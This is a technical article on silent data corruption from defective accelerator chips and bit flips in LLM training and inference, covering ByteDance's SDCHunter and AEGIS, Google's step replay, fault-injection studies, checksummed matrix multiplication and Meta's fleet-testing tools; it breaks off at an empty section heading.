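The 23 GPUs had their first errors in different kernels. Four had theirs in general matrix multiplication, and another four in a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, or "experts". Three had theirs in FlashAttention, a common kernel for the attention mechanism, and the remaining 12 were split evenly among six other kernels.

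The researchers took four chips that failed at matrix multiplication and tested them in each number format. One gave wrong results only in fp32 and another only in fp64, the 64-bit format. The other two gave wrong results in fp32, fp64, 8-bit integers and tf32, a shortened form of fp32 for tensor cores. All four were correct in bf16 and fp16. Matrix multiplication is the most common operation in language-model training and typically uses bf16, so a test that only multiplied matrices in that format would have passed all four chips.

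The researchers suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. This is plausible, but bf16 arithmetic can fail too. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a second ByteDance study from the same conference, traced one fault to a single execution unit on one GPU. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong results for bf16 inputs, while its vector circuits handled the same inputs correctly. In an output of 768 by 2,048 numbers, the errors mostly appeared in groups of four at regular intervals.

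The researchers multiplied matrices on three defective GPUs while varying the size of the input numbers. In fp32, two of the GPUs made errors in every input range, and the third made errors only in certain ranges. The third GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, so later computation could easily mask them.

A defective GPU may not produce an error every time it runs the kernel and data that can trigger one. The researchers replayed the workload that had raised the alarm on each chip and counted how often it produced a wrong tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's output). The rate ranged from 100% of replays down to 10^−6%, or one in 100 million. At one replay a second, an error that rare would occur about once in three years. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and the loss diverged in only one run.

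The monitoring data did not reveal these faults. The defective GPUs' clock speeds and temperatures looked normal, and their status registers and performance counters were indistinguishable from those of healthy GPUs. The number of errors that ECC reported was unrelated to the number of wrong results, as expected for faults in arithmetic.

One badly degraded GPU, however, took 50 times as long as normal to multiply fp64 matrices, which a speed test would catch. *SDCs in the Wild* rules out memory as a source of silent corruption at ByteDance, but Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory changed one bit of a stored fp32 value between the forward and backward passes, and ECC did not report the change.

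### A crash in correct code

One incident in the study happened during training of a mixture-of-experts model. Before an expert layer runs, the training framework counts how many tokens each expert will receive and reserves memory for them. A kernel called scatter then marks which token goes to which expert, and the framework uses the marks to fill the reserved memory.

In the paper's simplified example, four tokens go alternately to two experts, so the plan is two tokens for each expert. If a defective GPU loses one of the four marks, only three rows of data arrive, but the plan still adds up to four. The framework can't divide three rows according to that plan, so the program stops with a shape-mismatch error.

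The paper's text places the corruption in the token count, while its code example places it in the scatter step. In both versions, two quantities that should match don't, and the program fails at the first line that requires them to match. An engineer who examines that line will find nothing wrong with it, because the bad value came from an earlier kernel that finished normally.

A similar case ended in a segmentation fault, an error that occurs when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. The framework divides each token's number by the vocabulary size and keeps the remainder, so that the result always falls within the table of word vectors. A defective GPU computed the remainder incorrectly, and a few lines of code later the framework tried to look up an entry that didn't exist.

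### Ten runs from one checkpoint

In the other incident, the training run did not crash, but its loss suddenly jumped, which is called a loss spike. The engineers started a second run from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked in a similar way. A repeated spike like this could come from a bug in the code or an unstable model.

The third and fourth runs then had no spike, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at completely different steps from the earlier failures. A bug would typically recur at the same step. The engineers stopped the training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one of the GPUs was defective.

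The runs without a spike revealed the hardware fault. If the GPU had failed at the same step every time, the spike would have looked like a software bug until somebody moved the job to other machines. Spikes like these also waste training time beyond the reruns, because any checkpoint saved after the corruption may contain bad weights, and training has to restart from an earlier one.

### Why engineers suspected software

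Both incidents looked like ordinary software problems. Shape mismatches and segmentation faults usually come from programming errors, and loss spikes also occur on healthy hardware when training becomes numerically unstable. According to *SDCs in the Wild*, engineers usually identify a hardware fault only after ruling out every software explanation, which can take weeks.

Suspecting software first is reasonable, because most anomalies are not caused by faulty hardware. When Google trained Gemini 2.5, its system repeated every step that produced suspicious measurements. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini Team's report on that model family, states that only 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption. Lei and colleagues' hardware fault detector also caught a bug in ByteDance's own training framework.

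A different result when the job is rerun does not prove that a GPU is defective, because the order of addition, and with it the result, can vary between runs on healthy hardware, for instance after a change in the network's layout. Scaling the job down to save money makes the comparison even less reliable. In one test, moving from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than putting a defective GPU among the 64 did.

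The loss is also a poor indicator of corruption. When the researchers deliberately altered 10% of tensor values, by 1% in one run and 10% in another, the loss initially changed by less than 5%. In *OpGuard*, which describes a ByteDance debugging tool, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of loss and gradient size, because an error gets diluted across millions of operations and the totals give little indication of where it began.

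Finding a defective GPU through reruns takes more computing the less often the GPU fails. ByteDance estimates that diagnosis takes 2.9% as much computing as the whole training run if the fault visibly changes the loss in 1% of steps, and 2.9 times as much as the whole run if it does so in 0.01% of steps.

### How SDCHunter finds the chip

ByteDance diagnoses defective GPUs with a system called SDCHunter, which uses deterministic replay to run the same work on different machines and compare their results. Any difference, however small, reveals a fault.

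This works only if training is deterministic. ByteDance's framework fixes the random seeds, so every replay makes the same random choices, such as the order of the training data. It turns off automatic kernel selection and replaces any kernel that adds numbers in a variable order. The chips also exchange and sum gradients in a fixed order. These settings stay on during normal training, because a replay with different kernels might not trigger the fault. They changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

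SDCHunter also relies on how large training jobs divide their work. A cluster contains many data-parallel groups, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Within each group, the model's layers are split across a chain of pipeline stages, each of which passes its results to the next.

After a crash or a loss spike, SDCHunter returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the groups into two replicas of the training job. Both replicas process the same data, so each group should produce exactly the same bits as its counterpart in the other replica. At every boundary between stages, SDCHunter computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the numbers passing through and compares it with the counterpart's. A mismatch shows where the two computations diverged. If the hashes alone can't show which replica is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third on spare healthy machines and accepts the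 majority result.

This phase takes fewer than 100 training steps and adds about 3% to the running time. SDCHunter removes the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour from the last checkpoint that passed the checks.

In a separate search for the individual GPU, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy group and compares the intermediate tensors layer by layer. The first tensor that differs identifies the kernel that produced it and the GPU that ran the kernel. Engineers then test that GPU with the vendor's diagnostic tools. If it passes, they replay the recorded workload repeatedly until the error returns.

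There are two phases because more detailed checks slow the job down more. In one measurement, comparing hashes only where chips communicate added 4.3% to the running time, while comparing them after every layer added 36.6%. Checking every kernel added 683.9%, making the job take almost eight times as long, which is tolerable for one step on a few machines but not for a whole cluster.

Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault. When the researchers added it to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chips. New NaN values also appeared.

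ByteDance says it can confirm a defective GPU within an hour. For an error that occurs once in 100 million replays, that would take about 28,000 replays a second, which is feasible only if engineers have already narrowed the workload to a very small kernel.

### What the stress tests missed

By the time ByteDance submitted the paper, SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents and identified 40 defective GPUs. The researchers checked how many of the confirmed defective GPUs other methods would have found:

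| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Vendor's hardware diagnostics | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, an open-source stress test | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Monitoring the loss and the size of the gradient | 25% |
| Checking whether optimiser and normalisation values stay within calculated bounds | 50% |
| Hardware Sentinel, Meta's analysis of software exceptions | 17.5% |
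| SDCHunter | 100% |

The first three are offline tests, and even the best of them missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. SDCHunter's perfect score is limited evidence of its accuracy, because it had found most of the confirmed cases itself. When the researchers injected errors into training, so that they knew the right answer, SDCHunter caught 91%.

The vendor's stress tests found two of the eight faulty machines in Lei and colleagues' data, compared with about 70% in earlier work at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to screening before deployment, which had already kept out some GPUs with the defects that stress tests detect most easily. Stress tests probably catch many obvious defects, but a GPU that has passed one may still be faulty. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot, and the fault returned a month later.

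Hardware Sentinel scored low, although Meta reports that it outperforms testing by 41% across Meta's data centres. It looks for suspicious patterns in software exceptions, but many GPU errors cause no exception, or cause one only after the wrong number has spread.

### How often it happens

Google encountered silent corruption while training its first Gemini models on TPUs. In *Gemini*, the Gemini Team (2023) expected it to affect training "every week or two". *SDCs in the Wild* doesn't give the size of ByteDance's fleet, so the 40 incidents it reports can't be compared directly with Google's estimate.

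Lei and colleagues recorded 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty chips, so the interval for a job of that size grew from about six days to about 15. The six known incidents in Meta's Llama 3 run also work out to about one every 15 days for 10,000 GPUs. These rates are surprisingly close for three companies with different chips and detection methods, though each company could count only the corruption it noticed.

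Each of the 18 incidents could be reproduced on the GPU where it occurred, which suggests defects rather than particle strikes. At the rough ground-level rate estimated for Google's Trillium chip, particle strikes would cause about three silent corruptions in the same number of hours. Lei and colleagues' detector checked only part of the computation, so it may have missed some corruptions, but defects appear to be the larger problem at ground level.

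For the first Gemini models, Google used deterministic replay to isolate wrong computations, tested idle machines, and kept spare machines ready to take over. By *Gemini 2.5*, its system could repeat a suspicious step immediately and compare checksums from each chip. This identified faulty chips within a few minutes, compared with many hours in earlier large runs. The system repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, so hardware had corrupted at least one step in about 6,700. If a step took ten seconds, that would be more than once a day. This is more frequent than the 2023 estimate, but one defective chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it.

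SDCHunter and Google's replay start when something looks wrong, whereas AEGIS, the system Lei and colleagues built, checks for errors throughout training. It verifies a sample of matrix multiplications with checksums and compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, a framework may discard some activations after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. On healthy hardware the two versions match bit for bit, so AEGIS only has to compare their fingerprints. AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86%.

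Only three of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found had caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. The other 15 would probably not have prompted anyone to run SDCHunter. More than half of the 23 GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild* were found because they disrupted training, so that study probably over-represents faults with visible effects. AEGIS also missed a faulty GPU that engineers found later, which had corrupted a part of the model that AEGIS did not check.

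## What corrupted arithmetic does to a model in training

Most of the silent corruption that ByteDance's AEGIS detector caught had no visible effect on training. Researchers have studied what such errors do to the finished model by training on hardware known to be defective and by injecting faults on healthy chips. Most runs produce a model about as good as one trained without errors. A few produce a useless model, and some produce a worse one even though nothing looked wrong during training.

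### Fifteen faulty nodes and their healthy partners

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. Some had started to fail only after they were used in training. The researchers paired each server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using the same data and a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. Healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

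An early error affects everything computed from it, which makes it hard to see how much new error the hardware adds later. The researchers therefore measured the errors at three levels, and at the first two they kept resetting the faulty node to the healthy node's values:

- **One submodule.** After each attention or feed-forward block, the two main parts of a transformer layer, they compared the outputs and overwrote the faulty node's with the healthy one's. The next block then started from correct input. They treated gradients in the backward pass the same way.
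- **One optimiser step.** They let errors build up within a step, then copied the healthy node's updated weights to the faulty node.
- **A whole training period.** They copied nothing and let the errors accumulate.

The submodule test used a 16-layer model with half the parameters of Llama 3 8B. Three nodes produced no errors. On Node 11, 2.9% of the values output by the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong. Node 15 corrupted fewer than one number in 100 trillion, and only in the backward pass. The errors often came in bursts, and some were very large. In one backward-pass tensor on Node 9, the wrong numbers differed from the correct ones by an average of nearly 10 trillion times the correct value.

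Much less of this error reached the gradient. In the single-step test, with a model the size of Llama 3 8B, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the true gradient's length on Node 11 and below 4% on the other nodes.

Over 2,500 steps without any correction, the loss curves on all 15 nodes looked like those on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted away from the healthy node's. Node 13's weights matched the healthy node's until step 450 and then diverged quickly. The drift was about equally fast on most nodes, although their error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption triggers the drift, while the shape of the loss surface largely determines its speed. Drift alone is weak evidence of harm, because shuffling the training data differently also produces different weights.

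### Two ruined models out of 90

The researchers also fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on the faulty nodes. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task, in this case six sets of multiple-choice questions. In 28 of the 90 runs, the model gave the same answers as the one tuned on a healthy node. In another 60, some answers changed but accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points. For comparison, shuffling the data differently on healthy hardware changed accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

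The other two runs, both on Node 6, ended with an accuracy of 0% on tasks where the healthy node reached 91% and 87%. In the first of these, the loss jumped too near the end of training for the model to recover. Similar jumps on Nodes 4 and 7 came earlier and did no lasting harm. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the two Node 6 models had probably stopped giving valid answers, which any test before release would reveal.

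A node's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Node 6 proved harmful, although it corrupted only about two in a billion attention outputs in the submodule test and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. Node 11 made the most errors but produced a normal model on all six tasks.

### Training conditions that make errors harmful

Further experiments at Amazon Web Services varied the training conditions on 12 faulty nodes. The standard model had 24 layers and trained from scratch for 5,000 steps. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. With a low rate, the final loss on the worst node was only 0.17% higher than on healthy hardware. With a rate ten times as high, training diverged on one node, and five nodes ended with a loss more than 0.5% above normal. The high rate also gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware, so choosing a safer rate means accepting a higher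 loss there.

Corruption did the most harm early in training. When the researchers ran the first 2,000 steps at the high learning rate on a healthy node and then moved training to the faulty nodes, the highest final loss was 0.05% above normal.

The errors also depended on model size. One node made no errors with the standard model but produced NaN values when the researchers trained a model with layers 2.7 times as wide. Wider layers may keep the chip busier, which can expose a defect, and they may produce more extreme numbers. Training still diverged when the researchers skipped every step that contained a NaN, because the gradients were already growing out of control.

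### How a wrong gradient outlasts the fault

A wrong gradient changes the weights and also enters the optimiser's memory. AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out some small corrections, it computes:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m/√v

Here w is the weight, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. The average m gives the direction of recent gradients, and v gives their typical size. Altenbernd and colleagues used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

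Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 1, so m and v are both 1 and the weight moves by η per step. A fault then makes the gradient 1,000 for a single step. This raises m to about 101 and v to about 1,001, and the weight moves by 3.2η. The next gradient is correct, but m takes dozens of steps to return to normal and keeps pushing the weight too far. Because v falls much more slowly, after 100 steps the weight is moving at about a thirtieth of its normal speed, and it needs about 5,800 steps to get back to half speed.

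The division by √v also limits the damage. However large the wrong gradient is, the weight can't move by much more than 3.2η in that step. With β₂ = 0.95, the same fault would move it by only 0.45η, and the weight would be back to half speed after about 190 steps. This may partly explain why the Amazon experiments found more harm at β₂ = 0.999, where six of the 12 nodes did clearly worse and the worst loss was 3.1% above normal, but the higher setting also made training less stable on healthy hardware.

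### What normalisation and clipping absorb

Normalisation layers in transformers rescale each token's activations to a standard size. If one of 4,096 activations becomes extremely large, a typical normalisation layer reduces it to about 64, the square root of 4,096, and shrinks the others to nearly zero. The token's information is lost, but the next block gets values it can handle, and the training step still includes thousands of other tokens.

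When the length ‖g‖ of the whole gradient exceeds a limit τ, gradient clipping multiplies every entry by τ/‖g‖. In the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, the limit was 1 and the length was normally about 2, but faults in the backward pass raised the length to between 100 and 10^19. Clipping reduces the length of such a gradient to the limit, but the wrong entries still make up nearly all of the gradient.

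Sometimes the gradient's length ‖g‖ became infinite. The clipping factor τ/‖g‖ is then zero, so that step's data has no effect and the optimiser updates the weights from its old averages. In a large job, one defective chip could waste a step for thousands of others. Turning clipping off was worse, because a single corrupted gradient then made v, the running average of squared gradients, infinite. The updates became zero and training stopped making progress.

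### Three studies with injected faults

Faulty nodes are rare, and researchers can't choose when or where they fail. With fault injection, they can choose both. Altenbernd and colleagues used it to study intermittent and permanent faults, as did *LLM-PRISM*, and *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to study transient ones.

| Study | Models | Fault | Share of steps affected | Outcome |
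|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | LLaMA with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters | One exponent bit in the inputs to backward-pass matrix multiplications | A new fault every 100 steps on average, lasting 1 to 5 steps | Loss 0.08 to 0.12 higher after 10,000 steps |
| *LLM-PRISM* | GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters | Error patterns from simulated permanent defects, on one of 16 GPUs | 0.1% to 100% | 57–76% of 7,664 runs ended within 1% of normal |
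| Xia and colleagues | SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M | Four bits in each of 100,000 numbers, on one GPU | 1% | Some errors faded, others left a lasting rise in loss |

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit position in turn and found that only exponent flips had a measurable effect. They then injected faults separately into each of the smallest model's five forward and ten backward matrix-multiplication kernels, and the loss rose almost only for the backward ones. The effect depended strongly on how often faults occurred. When a fault hit one backward kernel at every step, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38, compared with 4.30 without faults. With a fault at one step in ten it was 4.77, at one in 100 it was 4.33, and at one in 1,000 there was no difference. In the longer runs, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

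*LLM-PRISM* measured the finished models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Normal training gave a perplexity of 28.5. Faults in up to 1% of steps made no detectable difference, while faults in 5% or more could do harm, especially early in training. When a defect corrupted every step in fp16, the median run still reached 28.6, but the worst 5% ended above 192.

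The number format affected how training failed. With the smaller model, 11% of fp16 runs finished with changed perplexity and 17% crashed, compared with 6% and 27% for bf16, and 0.5% and 42% for fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format. *LLM-PRISM* calls fp8 the most resilient because its surviving runs were so close to normal, although it crashed most often. Crashes may be preferable for deployment, since a crashed run doesn't produce a subtly damaged model. The paper attributes the crashes to a narrow number range, but that can't explain why bf16, which has a wider range than fp16, crashed more often.

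Some of the larger models had near-normal perplexity but scored measurably worse on tests of filling in missing words and resolving pronouns. GPT-2 models of this size are weak at such tasks, so the lower scores are only modest evidence of hidden damage.

A model can also adapt to a defective chip. In *ML Accelerator Reliability*, Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on a simulated chip with one bit permanently stuck at zero. Accuracy looked normal during training, with the fault present. The model was far less accurate when tested without the fault, and this accuracy fell further as training continued. They theorize that the model had learned to work with the fault. If so, testing a model on the chip it was trained on could hide the damage until the model is deployed on healthy hardware.

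### Errors that fade and errors that last

Xia and colleagues compared the effects of faults in different components of a transformer. For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, then compares queries with keys to set how much of each token's value to use. Faults in the values and the feed-forward blocks made the loss jump, but the effect faded over later steps. Faults in the queries and keys changed the loss little at first but caused the largest increase in loss at the end.

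Attention converts the comparison scores into weights between 0 and 1, which hides the size of any error in the scores. The model still attends to the wrong tokens, and the resulting gradients change its parameters. A monitor that checks for large activations or loss spikes can therefore miss the forward-pass faults with the longest-lasting effects.

The three studies' results differ on which part of training is most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass largely robust, whereas Xia and colleagues found that faults in queries and keys caused lasting harm. The size of the faults may explain the difference, since Altenbernd and colleagues changed single bits in a small part of one GPU, while Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time.

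*LLM-PRISM* found that errors in the forward pass were also harmful, as were errors in the gradients passed back from one layer to the next. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, which the paper attributes to averaging across GPUs and to the optimiser's running averages. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so they had no averaging across GPUs, and they say the running averages prolong the damage. Both effects are possible. Averaging over 16 GPUs makes a modest error negligible, but an error of 10^19 is still enormous after division by 16. The backward-pass faults in Altenbernd and colleagues' work may also have affected the layer-to-layer gradients that *LLM-PRISM* found vulnerable.

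### Repeating suspicious steps

Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeat the training step when they see one. Their detector added about 1% or less to the running time, and repeating the flagged steps brought the final loss back to normal for all three model sizes. The detector would also respond to harmful updates with other causes.

Xia and colleagues compute every query and key twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, they check whether activations on one GPU grow unusually compared with those on the others. If a check raises an alarm, the program repeats the step before updating the weights.

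Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass makes the gradients less sensitive to bit flips. A gradient of 2^−20 has the bf16 exponent field 01101011, and flipping the fifth bit from the right multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program multiplies the loss by 2^15, the gradient becomes 2^−5 and its exponent field becomes 01111010. The same flip then divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less harm. The program divides the gradient by 2^15 before updating the weights, so a correct gradient has the same effect as it would without scaling.

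The team compared several defences while training a new model with the design of Llama 3.2-1B, injecting 813 faults in 814 steps:

| Defence | Extra time per step | Perplexity increase, 10 wrong numbers per fault | Perplexity increase, 100,000 wrong numbers per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training diverged |
| Check for infinity and NaN | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.6 |
| ATTNChecker, checksums in attention | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.4 |
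| Repeating harmful updates, after Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| Complete system of Xia and colleagues | 1.65% | About 0 | 0.17 |

On a second model, Qwen3-0.6B, the complete system added 6.76% to step time. These measurements come from steps without faults, so they leave out the time spent repeating steps. The method that repeats harmful updates added 12.1%, far above the 1% or less that its inventors measured, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the implementation and the training setup.

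The system's alarms caught only 43% of the small forward-pass faults on the Llama model and 86% of the large ones. Scaling the gradients provided most of the protection against small faults, and on its own reduced the perplexity increase to 0.07.

Both teams switched the fault off when they repeated a step. That is realistic for a particle strike, but a permanent defect could corrupt the repeated step too. It could also corrupt both copies of a query in the same way, so that their fingerprints match. ByteDance's SDCHunter avoids this problem by repeating the work on different machines.

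Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare copy of the model to a large job. At each step it would repeat the work of one data-parallel group and compare the gradients. With 100 groups, the spare copy would need about 1% more hardware and check each group once every 100 steps.

### Range checks

Checking for infinity and NaN takes almost no compute, and many training programs already do it, but the check misses wrong numbers that remain finite. In *LLM-PRISM*, skipping steps whose loss was infinite or NaN turned many crashes into temporary spikes, but some fp16 runs still finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal.

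The Amazon experiments tested two ways of limiting each gradient entry separately. A fixed limit tight enough to prevent divergence raised the loss on healthy hardware by 2.2%. A limit based on each weight's recent gradients worked better. It raised the loss on healthy hardware by 0.6%, and the worst faulty node's loss was 0.8% above the healthy node's. Neither method stopped the NaN values in the wider model.

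### Checksummed matrix multiplication

A checksum like the one Napolean and colleagues built for integers can also verify the floating-point multiplications in training. In its simplest form, it compares the row sums of C = AB with A multiplied by the row sums of B. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how a second checksum can locate and correct an error. It multiplies the columns by 1, 2, 3 and so on before adding them. If the number in column 3 is too large by 5, the plain sum is off by 5 and the weighted sum by 15. Dividing 15 by 5 gives the column, and subtracting 5 repairs the number. The repair assumes at most one error per row, but a defective chip can cause several.

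With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. The standard formula for the tolerance is valid only if Ku is at most 0.01, where K is the number of products summed in each result and u is the format's relative rounding error. For K = 4,096, Ku is about 0.0005 in fp32 but about 32 in bf16.

Ma and colleagues ran into this problem. The check raised false alarms on healthy nodes in bf16, and in fp32 it flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 faulty nodes. They suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, that the extra work slowed the chips and made faults rarer, or that the faults occurred outside matrix multiplication. ByteDance's data somewhat support the last explanation, since only four of its 23 defective GPUs had their first error in general matrix multiplication, though some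 of the other kernels also multiply matrices.

Two 2026 papers set the tolerance in other ways. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla measured rounding differences in 20,000 error-free bf16 multiplications and chose a tolerance meant to give one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 76% of single-bit flips in the exponent and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Gao and colleagues calculate the tolerance from the average and spread of the numbers in each matrix. Their check gave no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five exponent bits in bf16, but it slowed multiplication on Ascend AI chips by an average of 12%. Checking before the chip rounds its result to 16 bits makes the test about 1,000 times finer, but developers have to modify the kernel.

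If a checksum misses flips in the lowest fraction bits, it may not matter much, since Altenbernd and colleagues saw no measurable effect from fraction flips. The larger gap in protection is in operations that have no such checksum.

### From small experiments to production runs

The injected faults were much more frequent than the corruption that companies report. Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 imply that hardware corrupted at least one step in about 6,700. Corrupting one step in 1,000 had no measurable effect on the loss in one study, and corrupting one in 100 had no detectable effect on perplexity in another. A defective GPU in production is also usually one of thousands, whereas Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty node. Both differences suggest that corruption harms the average production run less than it harmed the experimental ones.

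Other differences could make these experiments understate the problem. None of them used a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, and the Amazon results suggest that larger models can expose defects that smaller ones do not. Ma and colleagues trained from scratch for only 2,500 steps, which may have been too few for loss spikes to appear. Monitoring can also hide faults. Node 14 rarely made errors when the researchers checked every submodule, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step.

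*LLM-PRISM* injected faults using patterns from a simulation of the H100's circuits. These patterns are closer to a real defect than random bit flips, but the error rates came from a range assumed to be plausible. A defect that rarely causes errors could still ruin a model if it caused a loss spike shortly before the end of training, as on Node 6. Developers can limit that risk by keeping earlier checkpoints and testing the final model on different hardware.

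## Bit flips while a model is in use

A model in training can often recover from a wrong number, because later steps keep adjusting its weights. Once developers deploy the model, the weights stay fixed, so nothing in normal operation corrects an error in them, and every answer goes straight to a user or another program. Meta has described how it handles this risk in the recommendation models that choose posts, videos and advertisements for its users.

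### How much one flipped weight matters

The harm from a flipped bit depends on where in the model it lands. In *PVF*, Jiao, Lin and colleagues at Meta (2024) proposed measuring this with the parameter vulnerability factor (PVF), the probability that corrupting a given weight or group of weights makes the model's output wrong.

They measure PVF by fault injection. They load a trained model, choose a group of weights, flip a random bit somewhere in it and run the model on a test input. They repeat this N times with a new flip and a new input each time, and count D, the number of correct predictions that became wrong:

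PVF = D / N

The main example is DLRM, Meta's open-source recommendation model, which predicts whether a user will click on an item. Its embedding tables turn categories, such as the ID of a post, into lists of numbers, and each prediction reads only a few rows of these tables. A small network called the bottom MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes numerical inputs such as age. The top MLP combines the results into a prediction.

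Over a million trials, one bit flip in the top MLP gave a PVF of 0.4%, or four wrong predictions per 1,000. For the embedding tables, PVF was below 0.0001%, because few predictions read the row with the flipped bit. With 128 flips at once, PVF rose to 40% for the top MLP and 10% for the bottom MLP, but stayed below 0.0001% for the tables. Flipping bit 30, the highest exponent bit in fp32, did the most harm.

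PVF can show which memory most needs protection. The tables hold about 540 million weights and the top MLP holds 320,001, about 0.06% of the total. If one bit flips at a random place in the weights, the probability that it lands in the top MLP and spoils a given prediction is

0.0006 × 0.004 = 2.4 × 10^−6

The corresponding figure for the tables is below 1 × 10^−6, although they are about 1,700 times larger. The bottom MLP is half the size of the top one and less vulnerable. Protecting only the 1.3-megabyte top MLP would therefore prevent roughly half or more of the wrong predictions.

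PVF is an average over many different flips, but on a real server one particular bit flips and stays flipped until someone reloads the model. If bit 30 caused all the errors in the top MLP, 31 out of 32 flips would have no effect, and the other would corrupt about 13% of predictions. The average of four in 1,000 is therefore useful for planning across a large fleet, but it doesn't predict how a single faulty server will behave.

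### Memory errors on Meta's own chip

Meta's own inference chip, MTIA 2i, uses a low-power type of memory without built-in ECC, according to *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The memory controller can compute the check bits instead, but this slows the chip. Since recommendations are statistical anyway, the engineers considered running without ECC.

They first collected data from 1,700 servers, 24% of which had memory errors. Usually only one of a server's 24 chips was affected, so about 1% of the chips had errors. The engineers then injected errors to see which data were most sensitive. Flips in the table rows, in the indices that select those rows, or in certain bits of the other weights could produce NaN values or corrupted outputs, in some cases with high probability. This is compatible with the tables' low PVF because PVF averages over many predictions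 that never read the flipped row.

Protecting only the sensitive regions, as PVF would suggest, required a difficult trade-off between speed and safety. Checking the memory with software hashes was too slow. The product teams already monitored for problems such as a drop in advertising revenue, but so many memory errors would have caused more alarms than people could handle.

Jiao and colleagues call PVF critical to error-management decisions for the chip, but Meta ultimately turned on ECC for all of the chip's memory, which reduced throughput by 10–15%. Even so, the chip cost an average of 44% less to own and operate than GPUs for the models Meta had moved to it.

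### Finding faulty machines in the fleet

ECC doesn't check arithmetic, so Meta also searches its data centres for chips that calculate wrongly. Meta described three tools for this in 2025:

| Tool | What it checks | When it runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner | Whether a machine passes targeted tests and runs at normal speed | During maintenance, covering the fleet every 45 to 60 days | Longer maintenance |
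| Ripple | Whether short calculations give the expected results | Alongside normal work, covering the fleet within days | Milliseconds to seconds of computing per test |
| Hardware Sentinel | Whether software exceptions point to one processor core | On exceptions that arise during normal work | Analysis only, with no test time |

In an earlier post, Meta (2022) reported that it had run 68 million Fleetscanner tests, which took about 4 billion seconds, or 127 years, of machine time. Each test took about a minute on average. Ripple ran about 2.5 billion much shorter tests a month.

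Ripple and Fleetscanner could both find about 70% of the faulty processors, but Ripple took 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Fleetscanner alone found another 23%, and Ripple alone found the remaining 7%. These figures are for ordinary processors, and Meta expects the split to differ for other kinds of defect.

In 2022, Fleetscanner tested each machine once every 180 days on average. If a defect appears at a random time between two tests, the average delay before the next test is half the interval, or about 90 days. Testing every 45 to 60 days reduces that delay to 23 to 30 days. The faulty machine may keep serving users until then, and for longer if the test misses the defect.

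Hardware Sentinel needs no schedule, but it relies on software exceptions, and a wrong recommendation normally raises none. Many of the GPU errors at ByteDance raised none either. Testing also missed many defective machines at Google. On the server platform where tests before the first workload found 12% of defective machines, Mitra and colleagues report that later tests found another 29%, so more than half were found in some other way.

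### Which flips change a language model's answer

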